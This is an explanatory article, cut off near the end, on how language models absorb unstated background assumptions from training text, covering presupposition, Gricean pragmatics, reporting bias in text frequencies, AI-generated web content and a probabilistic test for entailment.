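# How language models absorb unstated background assumptions from training text

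## What ordinary text leaves unsaid

People leave unsaid most of what they expect others to know. A listener who hears "I have to walk my dog" understands it by assuming that people keep dogs as pets, that dogs need exercise, that the speaker will go along rather than just open the door, and that both will return after half an hour or so. *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions* (Weir, Poliak and Van Durme, 2020) uses the same remark as an example. Alice says it to Bob without first telling him that she is a person, that people have dogs and that dogs need walking. These are all background assumptions, things a speaker or writer takes for granted and does not state, but which the audience needs in order to understand or act correctly.

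Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other people, which leaves out much of the background. Long before these models existed, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed the brittleness of the AI programs of their day on a lack of everyday knowledge, and proposed to spend a decade building a large store of it. Language models instead got whatever background knowledge they have largely from the text, without anyone having entered it by hand.

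### Predicting the next word

A language model is a system that its developers train to predict the next piece of text from what precedes it. The pieces are words or fragments of words. For a text of $N$ words, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its probabilities for each word given all the words before it:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The training text is a very large collection of web pages, books, encyclopedias and program code. The training procedure goes through it passage by passage. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary, and the procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. Some older models, including BERT, instead learned to predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. Weir and colleagues describe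 BERT's training text as a collection of books plus the English Wikipedia.

A decent language model gives "dog" a high probability after "I have to walk my". It could do that from the frequency of the phrase alone, without encoding the fact that dogs need exercise. Training doesn't check for such facts. It reinforces a background assumption only where the assumption helps predict words that somebody actually wrote. Suppose a dog's owner breaks a leg in the second paragraph of a story and telephones a neighbor in the fourth. A model will predict the fourth paragraph better if it has somehow connected broken legs, walks, and dogs that still have to go out. Developers of chatbots train their models further on conversations and tasks, but this training builds on what the models have already learned from prediction.

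### Three kinds of unsaid knowledge

Some of what a speaker leaves unstated still shows in the wording. A presupposition is a proposition that the wording of a sentence marks as already accepted. Someone who says "my dog is ill" takes for granted that she has a dog and presents the illness as news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many words and constructions that work this way. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and "it was Jesus who set me free" presupposes that somebody set the speaker free.

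The usual test for a presupposition is whether it survives when the sentence is denied, turned into a question, or put after "if". "My dog isn't ill", "Is my dog ill?" and "If my dog is ill, I'll stay at home" all still presuppose that the speaker has a dog. Ordinary entailments, which are true in every situation in which the original sentence is true, don't survive this test. For example, "I walked my dog" entails that the speaker moved her legs, while "I didn't walk my dog" doesn't, though it still presupposes that she has a dog. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to explain presupposition. One tradition, which goes back to Frege and Strawson, holds that a sentence with a false presupposition is neither true nor false. Robert Stalnaker proposed studying what people take for granted when they speak, rather than what sentences require. On either account, a reader who has never heard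 of the speaker can tell from "my" that the dog exists.

No word in the remark gives that sort of clue that dogs need exercise. The speaker expects the listener to know it. Lenat and colleagues described common sense as the knowledge that an encyclopedia would leave out because its readers already have it. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses at length an example from the philosopher John Searle. A customer in a restaurant orders a steak with fried potatoes. He takes it for granted that the waiter will bring the meal to his table and not to his house, and that the steak will not be encased in concrete. He mentions neither point, yet a waiter who got either one wrong would not have carried out the order. Searle reserved the term "background assumptions" for cases like these, where the sentence contains no sign of what the speaker assumes, but in its broader sense the term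 also covers presuppositions.

What writers can expect readers to know depends on the audience. Cardiologists write "myocardial infarction" to one another without explanation, but a leaflet for patients explains that it means a heart attack. So one writer often explains what another leaves out. Someone who writes about walking the dog doesn't mention how much exercise it needs, but a handbook for new owners does, and a large enough collection of text will probably include the handbook. Many of these assumptions are also only generally true. Weir and colleagues study what the linguist Ellen Prince called stereotypic tacit assumptions, such as that bears have claws or that countries have presidents, even though many countries don't have one.

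Other knowledge appears in no handbook because everyone who can read one already has it. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that people are born with some of it and learn the rest before they learn language, by handling things and moving about. Their examples include that an object cannot be in two places at once, that solid things tend to keep their shape and color, that nobody can grab what is out of reach or walk through a wall, and that people do things for reasons. They add facts about word meaning that speakers learn along with the words and hardly ever state, such as that "above" excludes "below" and that whoever dies is then dead. Such knowledge does occasionally appear in print. The two-places example is in both their paper and the one by Lenat and colleagues, each time as an example of what people don't need to be told.

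The dog remark draws on all of this. Its wording implies that the speaker has a dog. People who live around pets know that dogs need exercise, and that walking one means going along and bringing it home. Even a toddler knows that a dog out in the park is not asleep in its basket. The boundaries are not sharp, though. Serving the steak in concrete would break restaurant custom, and it would also make the steak impossible to chew. It is hard to say which of the two the customer is relying on.

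### Why people leave so much out

The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each person expects the other's contributions to suit the purpose at hand. One of the more specific expectations is the maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, but no more. Grice compares this to mending a car with someone's help. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

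Grice had doubts about the second half, the rule against saying too much. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, or that a separate requirement to be relevant might already rule it out. But he also saw that surplus information can mislead, because hearers look for the point of it. In his opening example, A asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and B answers that he is doing well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Even if the last part is true, A will wonder what B is hinting at, perhaps that the friend is the type to give in to temptation. In the same way, someone who says "I have to walk my dog, and the dog will be coming back with me" makes her listener wonder whether she has walked other dogs that didn't come back. Spelling out the obvious suggests that it was in doubt, so a writer who wants readers to form the right picture has good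 reason to leave it out.

The maxim doesn't settle what counts as obvious. That depends on common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take each other to accept already. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know, but neither can count on the other knowing. If she had written to them jointly, they could. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all of them accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Accepting a proposition is weaker than believing it, so people can go along with something for the sake of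 a story or an argument.

Common ground also grows as people talk, sometimes through information that no one asserts. Alice says she can't come to the meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he doesn't object, since people generally know whether they have a sister. From then on, both take it for granted that she has one. A presupposition can therefore convey new information if the hearer has no reason to resist it.

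Under the maxim, people should leave out what their audience doesn't need, which is mostly common ground, so omission is a normal part of competent communication. Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, adds a reason from the mechanics of speech. Speakers can produce at most seven or eight syllables a second, while listeners can follow a recording played at three times the speed of fast speech. Because speaking is slower than understanding, people gain by saying little and letting the listener work out the rest. This argument concerns speech, and most training text is writing, but it should also apply there because writing a page takes far longer than reading it.

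Searle's examples suggest that even a patient writer couldn't state everything an utterance takes for granted. Any utterance rests on an indefinite number of assumptions, and each sentence added to spell one out rests on more. "Cut the grass" leaves out the mower, and "Cut the grass with a mower" still leaves out that the mower should be running and should stay off the flower beds. The linguist Jerrold Katz disagreed, holding that for anything a speaker means, some sentence expresses it in full without help from the context. Recanati sides with Searle's examples, and points out that they are hard to reconcile with a principle much like Katz's that Searle himself had proposed earlier. The dispute makes little difference to the text that models learn from, because Katz agreed that people don't in fact spell everything out, and thought that relying on context saves a great many words. But if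 Searle is right, collecting more text will never produce a complete statement of the background, because no such statement is possible.

Writers also lack the feedback that speakers usually get, such as a puzzled look or a "what?" when they have assumed too much. A newspaper reporter, for example, must imagine a class of readers and infer what they share, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on common ground. Training text comes from millions of writers who made such guesses about different readers, and until recently hardly any of them had a language model in mind. As a result, how often the text mentions things is a poor guide to how often they occur or are true, a gap known as reporting bias.

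### Three ways to fail

A model trained on such text can make the same visible mistake about a background assumption for different reasons. Suppose a model writes a story in which a woman takes her dog to the park, and while they are there the dog barks at the postman from behind her front door. The model may never have learned that a dog in the park isn't also at home, because its training text contained too little evidence of this. Or it may have learned the assumption but failed to apply it. In that case, the model might answer correctly when asked directly whether a dog can be in two places at once, and then write the same story again.

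Asking the model directly about the assumption is a weaker way to tell these apart than it seems, because the question itself mentions the assumption and the story didn't. A correct answer may show only that a sentence stating the assumption appeared in the training text, possibly in a paper about common sense. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because a model may fail on one phrasing of the question and answer another correctly.

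The remaining failure occurs when a model learned an assumption from people whose situation differs from the user's. It can happen even when the model has the relevant knowledge and applies it correctly. Searle imagined a place where people slice grass into strips and sell it to customers who want a lawn in a hurry. A worker there who is told to "cut the grass" should use a blade that lifts turf, but a model trained on text from people with gardens will recommend a mower. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a related point about chatbots. People settle what they can take for granted partly by finding out that they are both dentists, or both from Singapore, and a chatbot belongs to no such community beyond the speakers of its language. Even a chatbot trained on dentists' writing has to work out from a few lines of text whether the user is a dentist. When the user gives no hint,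 it will most likely rely on the assumptions most common in its training text. Asking the model directly won't expose this failure if the people who wrote the test also have gardens, because they will mark the mower as the right answer.

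## How often text mentions things, compared with how often they happen

Nearly everyone has two eyes and one spleen, but people write about their eyes several hundred times as often. Gordon and Van Durme published this and similar comparisons in 2013 to warn researchers who were building programs to extract general knowledge from text. Such programs usually treated a claim as more reliable the more often it turned up. This sometimes works. For example, a program called KNEXT derived 327 times that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and only 126 times that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. But it also derived almost a million times that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen.

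KNEXT analyzes the grammar of a sentence and removes the particulars to leave a general claim. It would turn a sentence in which Molly hugs her neighbor into something like "A person may hug a person". By 2013 it had gathered 73 million different claims from newspapers, novels, blogs, Wikipedia and other sources. Gordon and Van Durme compared its counts with a Google collection that records how often n-grams, or short sequences of words, occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

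| Phrase | Count in web text | Times KNEXT derived the claim |
|---|---|---|
| his/her/my/your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| his/her/my/your spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

On the web, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", though everybody breathes thousands of times a day. In KNEXT's output, "breathed" is more common, at least partly because KNEXT discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim. Mentions of lateness outnumber mentions of punctuality by 15 to 1 in the web text. Some of those mentions must be about the hour, as in "it was late", but KNEXT counted only claims about people, and its ratio is above 2,000 to 1.

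### Mentions per occurrence

A short formula describes the distortion. For any kind of event $k$,

$$m_k = c\,n_k\,r_k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of mentions, $n_k$ is the number of times the event occurred, and $r_k$ is its reporting rate, meaning how many mentions an average occurrence gets. The constant $c$ depends on how much text there is and what period it covers. If every kind of event had the same reporting rate, mentions would be proportional to occurrences and counting them would be a fair way to learn about the world. Reporting bias is the variation in $r_k$.

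Calculating reporting rates requires knowing how often things happen, and nobody counts most everyday events. Crashes are an exception. Gordon and Van Durme took US government crash figures for 2006 and counted phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" in the web text. The last column shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
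| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The numbers in that column mean little by themselves. The crashes come from one year in one country, while the text had built up over many years, came from many countries, and presumably included plots of films. So 0.4 doesn't mean that four car crashes in ten got into print. But the mismatch belongs to the constant $c$, which drops out when one rate is divided by another:

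$$\frac{r_{\text{plane}}}{r_{\text{car}}}=\frac{m_{\text{plane}}/n_{\text{plane}}}{m_{\text{car}}/n_{\text{car}}}\approx\frac{7{,}276}{0.403}\approx 18{,}000$$

A plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash, and a motorcycle crash got six to seven times as many.

Even these ratios are rough, because $c$ cancels only if the mismatch is equally large for every vehicle. The figure of 83 looks too low to include small private planes, which also crash and get written about. Even if the true number were twenty times higher, a plane crash would still get about 900 times as many mentions as a car crash. The phrase counts must also miss many car crashes. When a local paper reports "a crash on the highway", it usually means a car crash, and leaves out the word "car" because readers will assume it.

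Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) avoids much of this trouble by comparing deaths and news coverage from the same country and year. It compares US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with mentions of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the US that year, the ratio was over 18,000. Heart disease's share of the coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths, so a death by homicide received more than 400 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease. Coverage was skewed in much the same way at all three outlets, despite their different politics.

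### What gets reported

Gordon and Van Durme proposed five hypotheses about what people put into text, which they illustrated but did not test. One is that people seldom mention what their audience would already expect. They don't describe someone as a man with two legs, or say that they paid for a book and then owned it. But they do say that they crashed the car and it was totaled, because a crash might have left only a dent. What readers expect also depends on what the writer has already said. Readers who learn that someone is a Canadian citizen will assume the person was born in Canada, so writers tend to mention the birthplace only when it is somewhere else, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

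Bergey (2023), in *Remarkable Features*, tested much the same idea on recorded conversations from 64 families with young children and between British adults. Bergey extracted adjectives together with the nouns they described, kept the concrete ones, and asked people online questions such as how common it is for a cow to be a brown cow. People answered on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". Across 4,779 different pairs, the typical rating was close to "sometimes", almost a full point below "about half the time", both when parents talked to children and when adults talked to adults. If people mentioned features as often as they met them, most pairs would have been rated toward "always", because typical features are the ones that things usually have. Parents of the youngest children mentioned typical features slightly more than other parents did, but even they mostly mentioned unusual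 ones, as did the children themselves. A later paper on this research, *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world*, reports the same pattern for all three groups.

Colors show the effect in writing too. "Green banana" is a more likely pair of words than "yellow banana", according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected people's judgments of the colors of 521 common objects, and found that text represented those colors inaccurately. Experimenters can measure the reporting rate directly in the laboratory, because they know what each speaker saw. In an experiment by Sedivy, described in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, people told a partner which of two drawings to move. They didn't need to mention color to be understood. The share who did so anyway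 was roughly thirty percent lower for things with a predictable color, such as yellow bananas, than for things like yellow cars. This difference is much smaller than the one for plane crashes, which suggests that expectedness alone doesn't produce the extreme ratios.

Another hypothesis is that people report what they value, even when it isn't surprising. Accounts of a forest fire give the number of people killed and homes destroyed, but rarely the number of chipmunks. Someone describing a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, although it is very common. Unusual hair is still overrepresented. In the web text, "brown hair" occurs only about one and a half times as often as "red hair", although the ratio of brown-haired to red-haired people is much higher. Gordon and Van Durme also expect unusual facts to go unmentioned when they are trivial. People are more likely to mention a pregnancy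 than a scratch on the left bicep, even though the scratch may be rarer.

These hypotheses can conflict. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and these deaths matter a great deal to the people concerned, yet newspapers hardly cover them. Our World in Data's explanation is that tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. Here expectedness seems to outweigh value, while in the forest fire example value matters more. Gordon and Van Durme don't say how to weigh the two, so their hypotheses can explain almost any count after the fact but would be hard to use to predict one.

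They also expect reporting rates to vary by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, while celebrity tabloids and business papers over-report other things. Heart disease has no single reporting rate, because medical journals mention it far more than most other texts do. Their remaining hypothesis is that some knowledge hardly ever gets into text. Their examples include the fact that nobody can walk through a wall, and the rule that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first has usually caused the third. For such knowledge $r_k$ is close to zero, so multiplying by it leaves almost no mentions, however often the thing happens.

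### Why more text doesn't correct the counts

Suppose a system estimates how common each kind of event is from its share of all mentions. That share is

$$\frac{m_k}{\sum_j m_j}=\frac{n_k\,r_k}{\sum_j n_j\,r_j}$$

The constant $c$ cancels again, so adding more text of the same kind doesn't change each event's share of the mentions. In the crash data, planes account for 23% of the mentions but about 0.002% of the crashes. A system that counted mentions would estimate that nearly a quarter of all crashes involve planes, and more text would only reduce the random error in that estimate. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would remove the distortion, but calculating that rate requires knowing how often the event happens, which is what the system was meant to estimate.

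More text does help with things that people rarely mention. Forty-seven thousand references to spleens are enough to learn that people have them, but not that practically everyone does. Later work on KNEXT addressed this with a rule that having a body part is nearly universal, regardless of how often text mentions it. It had no such rule for possessions, where the distortion remained. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of KNEXT's claims, people judged claims the program had derived at least twice to be better than those it had derived only once, but further repetition made hardly any difference.

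Sentences that state a frequency outright are also an unreliable guide to how often things happen. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, Gordon and Schubert observed that expressions such as "daily" and "every week" tend to accompany extraordinary claims. Their examples, from a large collection of British English, are clashes between students and security forces that happened almost daily and new viruses that turn up every week. The phrase "our weekly meeting" is more reliable because the writer takes the frequency for granted instead of reporting it as news.

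The same error can occur in a system that doesn't learn from text. People entered facts by hand into Cyc, a store of everyday knowledge that Lenat and colleagues proposed in 1985. According to Lenat, Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its records were famous. The entries were accurate, but the staff had had no reason to add ordinary people from those times.

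Training pushes a language model toward the frequencies in its text, though the model doesn't tally statements as KNEXT did. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that text frequencies are the right ones for some purposes. A program that works out the grammar of sentences needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow. Predicting the next word is a similar task. Text refers to a "plane that crashed" much more often than to a "plane that landed", so a model that assigned these phrases probabilities based on how often real planes crash or land would predict worse.

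A model may still get the facts right when someone asks how often planes crash. Gordon and Van Durme feared that, at worst, reporting bias might set an upper limit on what anyone can learn from text. But they also listed constructions that reveal an expectation indirectly, such as "Both my legs hurt", and a model could learn things from these that it can't learn from counts. Bergey found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was fairly good at judging how typical a feature is, while simpler models did poorly, so any limit is higher than counting alone would suggest.

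### Text written by models

Until recently, nearly everything mentioned on the web was there because a person thought it worth writing down. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of publicly accessible webpages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. It is highest, at 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and lowest, at 11.6%, on the most central sites. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate only 10% for English pages in July 2026, but over a third for pages published after ChatGPT's release. Much of the gap between the two overall estimates is probably because Bestvater and colleagues counted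 the pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes in both directions.

If models write a fraction $a$ of the text, the formula needs another term:

$$m_k \propto (1-a)\,n_k\,r_k + a\,q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is how often models mention $k$. Apart from information that users provide or the models look up, this frequency depends on what the models learned from earlier text and from their later training, and no longer on how often $k$ happens. A new model trained on such pages learns the earlier models' habits along with the human ones.

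AI-generated text differs from human writing in what it tends to mention. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) analyzed 11,800 stories by OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, fifty for each of 236 countries. In most of them, someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organizing community events. Romance is almost absent. A reader who knew people only from these stories would overestimate how often they hold festivals and underestimate how often they fall in love. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that web pages written by or with the help of AI scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages. Sentiment is a measure of tone, but the result suggests a bias unlike newspapers' bias towards reporting murders.

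Models also differ from human writers in what they state and what they leave implied. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with versions that five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote from prompts derived from each story. The models' narrators explained the theme 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the human authors. But the models named emotions outright in only 8% of stories, compared with 29% for the human authors, because they tended to describe physical signs such as a tightening chest or a cold sweat instead of using the word "afraid". A model trained on such stories would therefore see more explanations of theme but fewer explicit links between a tight chest and fear. These comparisons cover plot, tone and theme, so they don't show whether models mention yellow bananas and punctual people any more often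 than human writers do.

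## How omitted facts still shape the text around them

Writers rarely state that people have two legs, but many write sentences like "Both my legs hurt." Someone with one leg wouldn't write that, so the sentence implies that the writer has two. Gordon and Van Durme listed several kinds of sentence that imply unstated facts, for use by programs that search text for them. A language model doesn't search for these sentences, but it has to predict their words, and encoding the unstated facts helps it do so.

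### Wording that depends on an expectation

"Both" presupposes exactly two of something, so after "both my", a model should assign a higher probability to "legs", "eyes" or "parents" than to "nose". The fact that people have two legs also helps predict other text. A story about a skier who breaks a leg may later mention "the other leg" or "his good leg". A model that has connected these phrases with the number two can predict all of them better than one that has only stored the words "both my legs". Similarly, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people use money to buy things.

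In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" signals that something went against expectation, and the rest of the sentence names what people would have expected. Writers usually omit such a predictable result, but here it is in the text, so the model has to predict it. A model that gives "break" a high probability after "I dropped the glass, but it didn't" has learned something close to the rule that dropped glasses tend to break. Gordon and Van Durme's other examples include "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt", which suggests that crashes can hurt the driver. "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day, which nobody could learn from counting uses of the word "slept".

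A plain denial can also reveal an unstated assumption. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only because trees usually have them, whereas nobody bothers to say that a tree has no wheels. The words that follow "the tree had no" are therefore mostly things that people expect of trees, and a model that predicts them well has picked up part of that expectation. Text mentions spleens too rarely for counting to show that nearly everybody has one, but "He was born without a spleen" implies this, because it would not be news if many people lacked one.

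These inferences vary in strength. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies only that pencils are not always blue. "The hotel had no pool" shows that guests may hope for a pool, not that most hotels have one, and "I bought a ticket, but I didn't win" doesn't mean that lottery tickets usually win. A reader who knew nothing about trees or hotels would need more than one sentence about each to tell these cases apart. Comparing many sentences should help, because something that writers often deny but hardly ever assert is probably normal. People often write that a hotel had a pool, but they rarely write that a tree had branches without adding something about the branches.

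### The octopus argument

All of this is easy for a reader who understands "both", "but" and "no". A language model starts training without understanding any word, and Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that it can't learn meaning from text alone. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between those marks and what a speaker wants to communicate about something outside language. In their view, training data that contains only form doesn't have enough information for any system to learn that relation.

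"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can get away with vague praise, because praise followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a stick or a bear is.

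Bender and Koller give a narrower example, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs. They say that asking this model for a program's output would be unfair because its training left out that information, which is the point of their example. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which state what result a program should give for a particular input, and that a learner equipped to recognize them would have partial access to meaning. Their argument also doesn't cover systems that learn from photographs paired with text, or from sentence pairs that people have labeled. But they deny that more ordinary text would help, since people keep having new things to say about a changing world.

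When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots do much better, but this doesn't refute the argument, because their developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers and often on images, both of which go beyond form in Bender and Koller's sense.

The claim that text contains too little information about meaning is the more vulnerable step. People choose and order their sentences partly according to what they want to communicate. If that influence is regular enough, some of the meaning should be recoverable from the order.

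### Entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, test a theory of this kind that William Merrill developed in 2022 with Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a natural continuation. So which sentence comes next depends partly on what the sentences mean.

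The theory turns this into a test for entailment. Its simplest version assumes a speaker who knows the facts and picks true sentences at random. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats. The speaker can say "no cats", "at least one", "at least two" or "three", or can end the text. The end mark counts as a sentence that is always true.

| John's cats | What the speaker can truthfully choose | Probability of each choice |
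|---|---|---|
| 0 | "no cats", end | 1/2 |
| 1 | "at least one", end | 1/2 |
| 2 | "at least one", "at least two", end | 1/3 |
| 3 | "at least one", "at least two", "three", end | 1/4 |

The speaker can say "at least two" and then "at least one" only if John has two or three cats. Averaging over the four situations gives the probability of that sequence:

$$\tfrac14\left(0+0+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.0434$$

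Saying "at least two" twice has the same probability as saying "at least two" and then "at least one", 0.0434, because whenever "at least two" is true, "at least one" is also true and equally likely to be said. "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has a probability of 0.0434, but "at least one" said twice has a probability of 0.1059, because the speaker can also say it twice when John has one cat. Someone who saw only these probabilities, without knowing what a cat or a number is, could work out that "at least two" entails "at least one" and not the other way around.

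For this speaker, a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when $p(xy)=p(xx)$. The proof compares the two probabilities situation by situation. If $y$ is true wherever $x$ is, both sequences are equally likely in every situation. Any difference must come from situations $w$ in which $x$ is true and $y$ is false:

$$p(xx)-p(xy)=\sum_{w:\ x\text{ true},\ y\text{ false}}\frac{p(w)}{n_w^2}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of situation $w$ and $n_w$ is the number of sentences true in it. Every term in the sum is positive, so the difference is zero only if there are no such situations, which is what entailment means.

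Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The fuller version of the theory follows Grice's maxim of quantity and assumes that they weigh information against effort. After saying $x$ in situation $w$, the speaker says $y$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x,w)\propto \exp\big(i(y\mid x,w)-c(y)\big)$$

where $i$ is how much $y$ tells a listener who has already heard $x$, and $c$ is the cost of saying it, which is higher for longer sentences. Redundant sentences are now unlikely, but not impossible. The test for whether $x$ entails $y$ becomes

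$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\mathrm{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\mathrm{end})}$$

The left side compares saying $y$ after $x$ with stopping after $x$. If $x$ entails $y$, neither choice tells the listener anything new, so only the cost matters. The right side measures that cost straight after $y$ itself, where repeating $y$ is certainly redundant. For example, if a second "at least one" is half as likely as stopping, then "at least one" after "at least two" must also be half as likely as stopping. The converse can fail, according to an erratum to the theory that Merrill and colleagues mention. A rare pair of sentences that nearly contradict each other can also pass the test, because $y$ can be so informative in the few situations where it is true that this offsets the many where it is false.

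The theorem applies to facts that hold in every situation people talk about. Every sentence entails such a fact, because the sentence is never true when the fact is false. Suppose the speaker in the example could also say "John has fewer than four cats". After any first sentence, this would be exactly as likely as repeating that sentence. For a speaker who weighs information against effort, it would always be uninformative, and its probability relative to stopping would be the same after every sentence. The probability of ordinary news, by contrast, depends on what came before, and a truthful speaker never states a falsehood. So text could in principle show that nothing can be in two places at once, even if people hardly ever say so.

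But every such fact would show the same pattern. Two sentences that are true in every situation entail each other, so entailment alone can't distinguish "nothing can be in two places at once" from "whoever dies is then dead". A model would have to learn what each one is about from other sentences that use the same words. It would also have to distinguish sentences people almost never write from sentences they never write, which takes a great deal of text.

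### How much text the test needs

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how much text the test would require by counting how often sentences occur. Four-word sentences would need about $10^{10}$ training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would need about $10^{17}$, ten million times as many. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, because the researchers assumed that guessing the next word is roughly as hard as picking from twenty equally likely words.

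A language model can do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. The three researchers simulated speakers of an artificial language with seven sentences and three possible situations, and generated up to ten million texts. Even a very simple model, which predicted each sentence from the two before it, separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than counting did. The researchers were less hopeful about natural language, because the test requires the probability of saying $y$ twice in a row. People rarely do that, so a model can estimate this probability badly and still predict ordinary text well.

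### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues tried the test in 2024 on models that ranged from the smallest version of GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used sentence pairs that people had already labeled as entailed or not. For each pair, they took the four probabilities from the model and calculated a score:

$$\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\mathrm{end})}-\log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\mathrm{end})}$$

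The score should be close to zero for entailed pairs. The researchers expected it to be higher when the second sentence adds something new, because informative speakers should prefer such pairs.

The score separated the two groups better than chance on all four large general collections, and better than a method that used only sentence lengths. But the direction was wrong, because entailed pairs usually scored higher than the others. The models assigned a higher probability, not a lower one, to a writer continuing with something that already followed. The reversal remained when the researchers left out contradictory pairs. On the general collections, models that predicted ordinary text better also tended to separate the pairs better. When another model, Pythia, was trained, the reversed score improved sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens (words or word fragments).

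The score may measure shared words rather than meaning. Entailed sentences often repeat words from the sentence before, which makes them easier to predict. Bender and Koller cite earlier evidence that BERT had relied on overlapping words in one of the same collections. The researchers' artificial examples suggest that word overlap isn't the whole explanation. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", though each repeats one name. The reversed score still worked on pairs like these. It failed on sentences with "and" and "or", where the original direction worked better. For example, "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but people would rarely say the second sentence after the first.

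To find out why the direction was reversed, the researchers looked for redundant sentences in books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and online answers. They used two automatic classifiers to check whether the first five sentences of a six-sentence passage entailed the sixth, then read the cases on which both agreed. The share of redundant sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news stories. Under the theory, a redundant sentence that competes with just one equally long sentence carrying ten units of information should appear at most once in $e^{10}$ times. The researchers put this at about 1 in 100,000, although $e^{10}$ is closer to 22,000. Either limit is far below the rates they found.

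Just under half of the redundant sentences repeated something, often for emphasis. One restaurant reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then insisted that it was not an orange. About a third of the redundant sentences were summaries or conclusions. For example, a remark that the oysters were disappointing followed several sentences about what was wrong with them.

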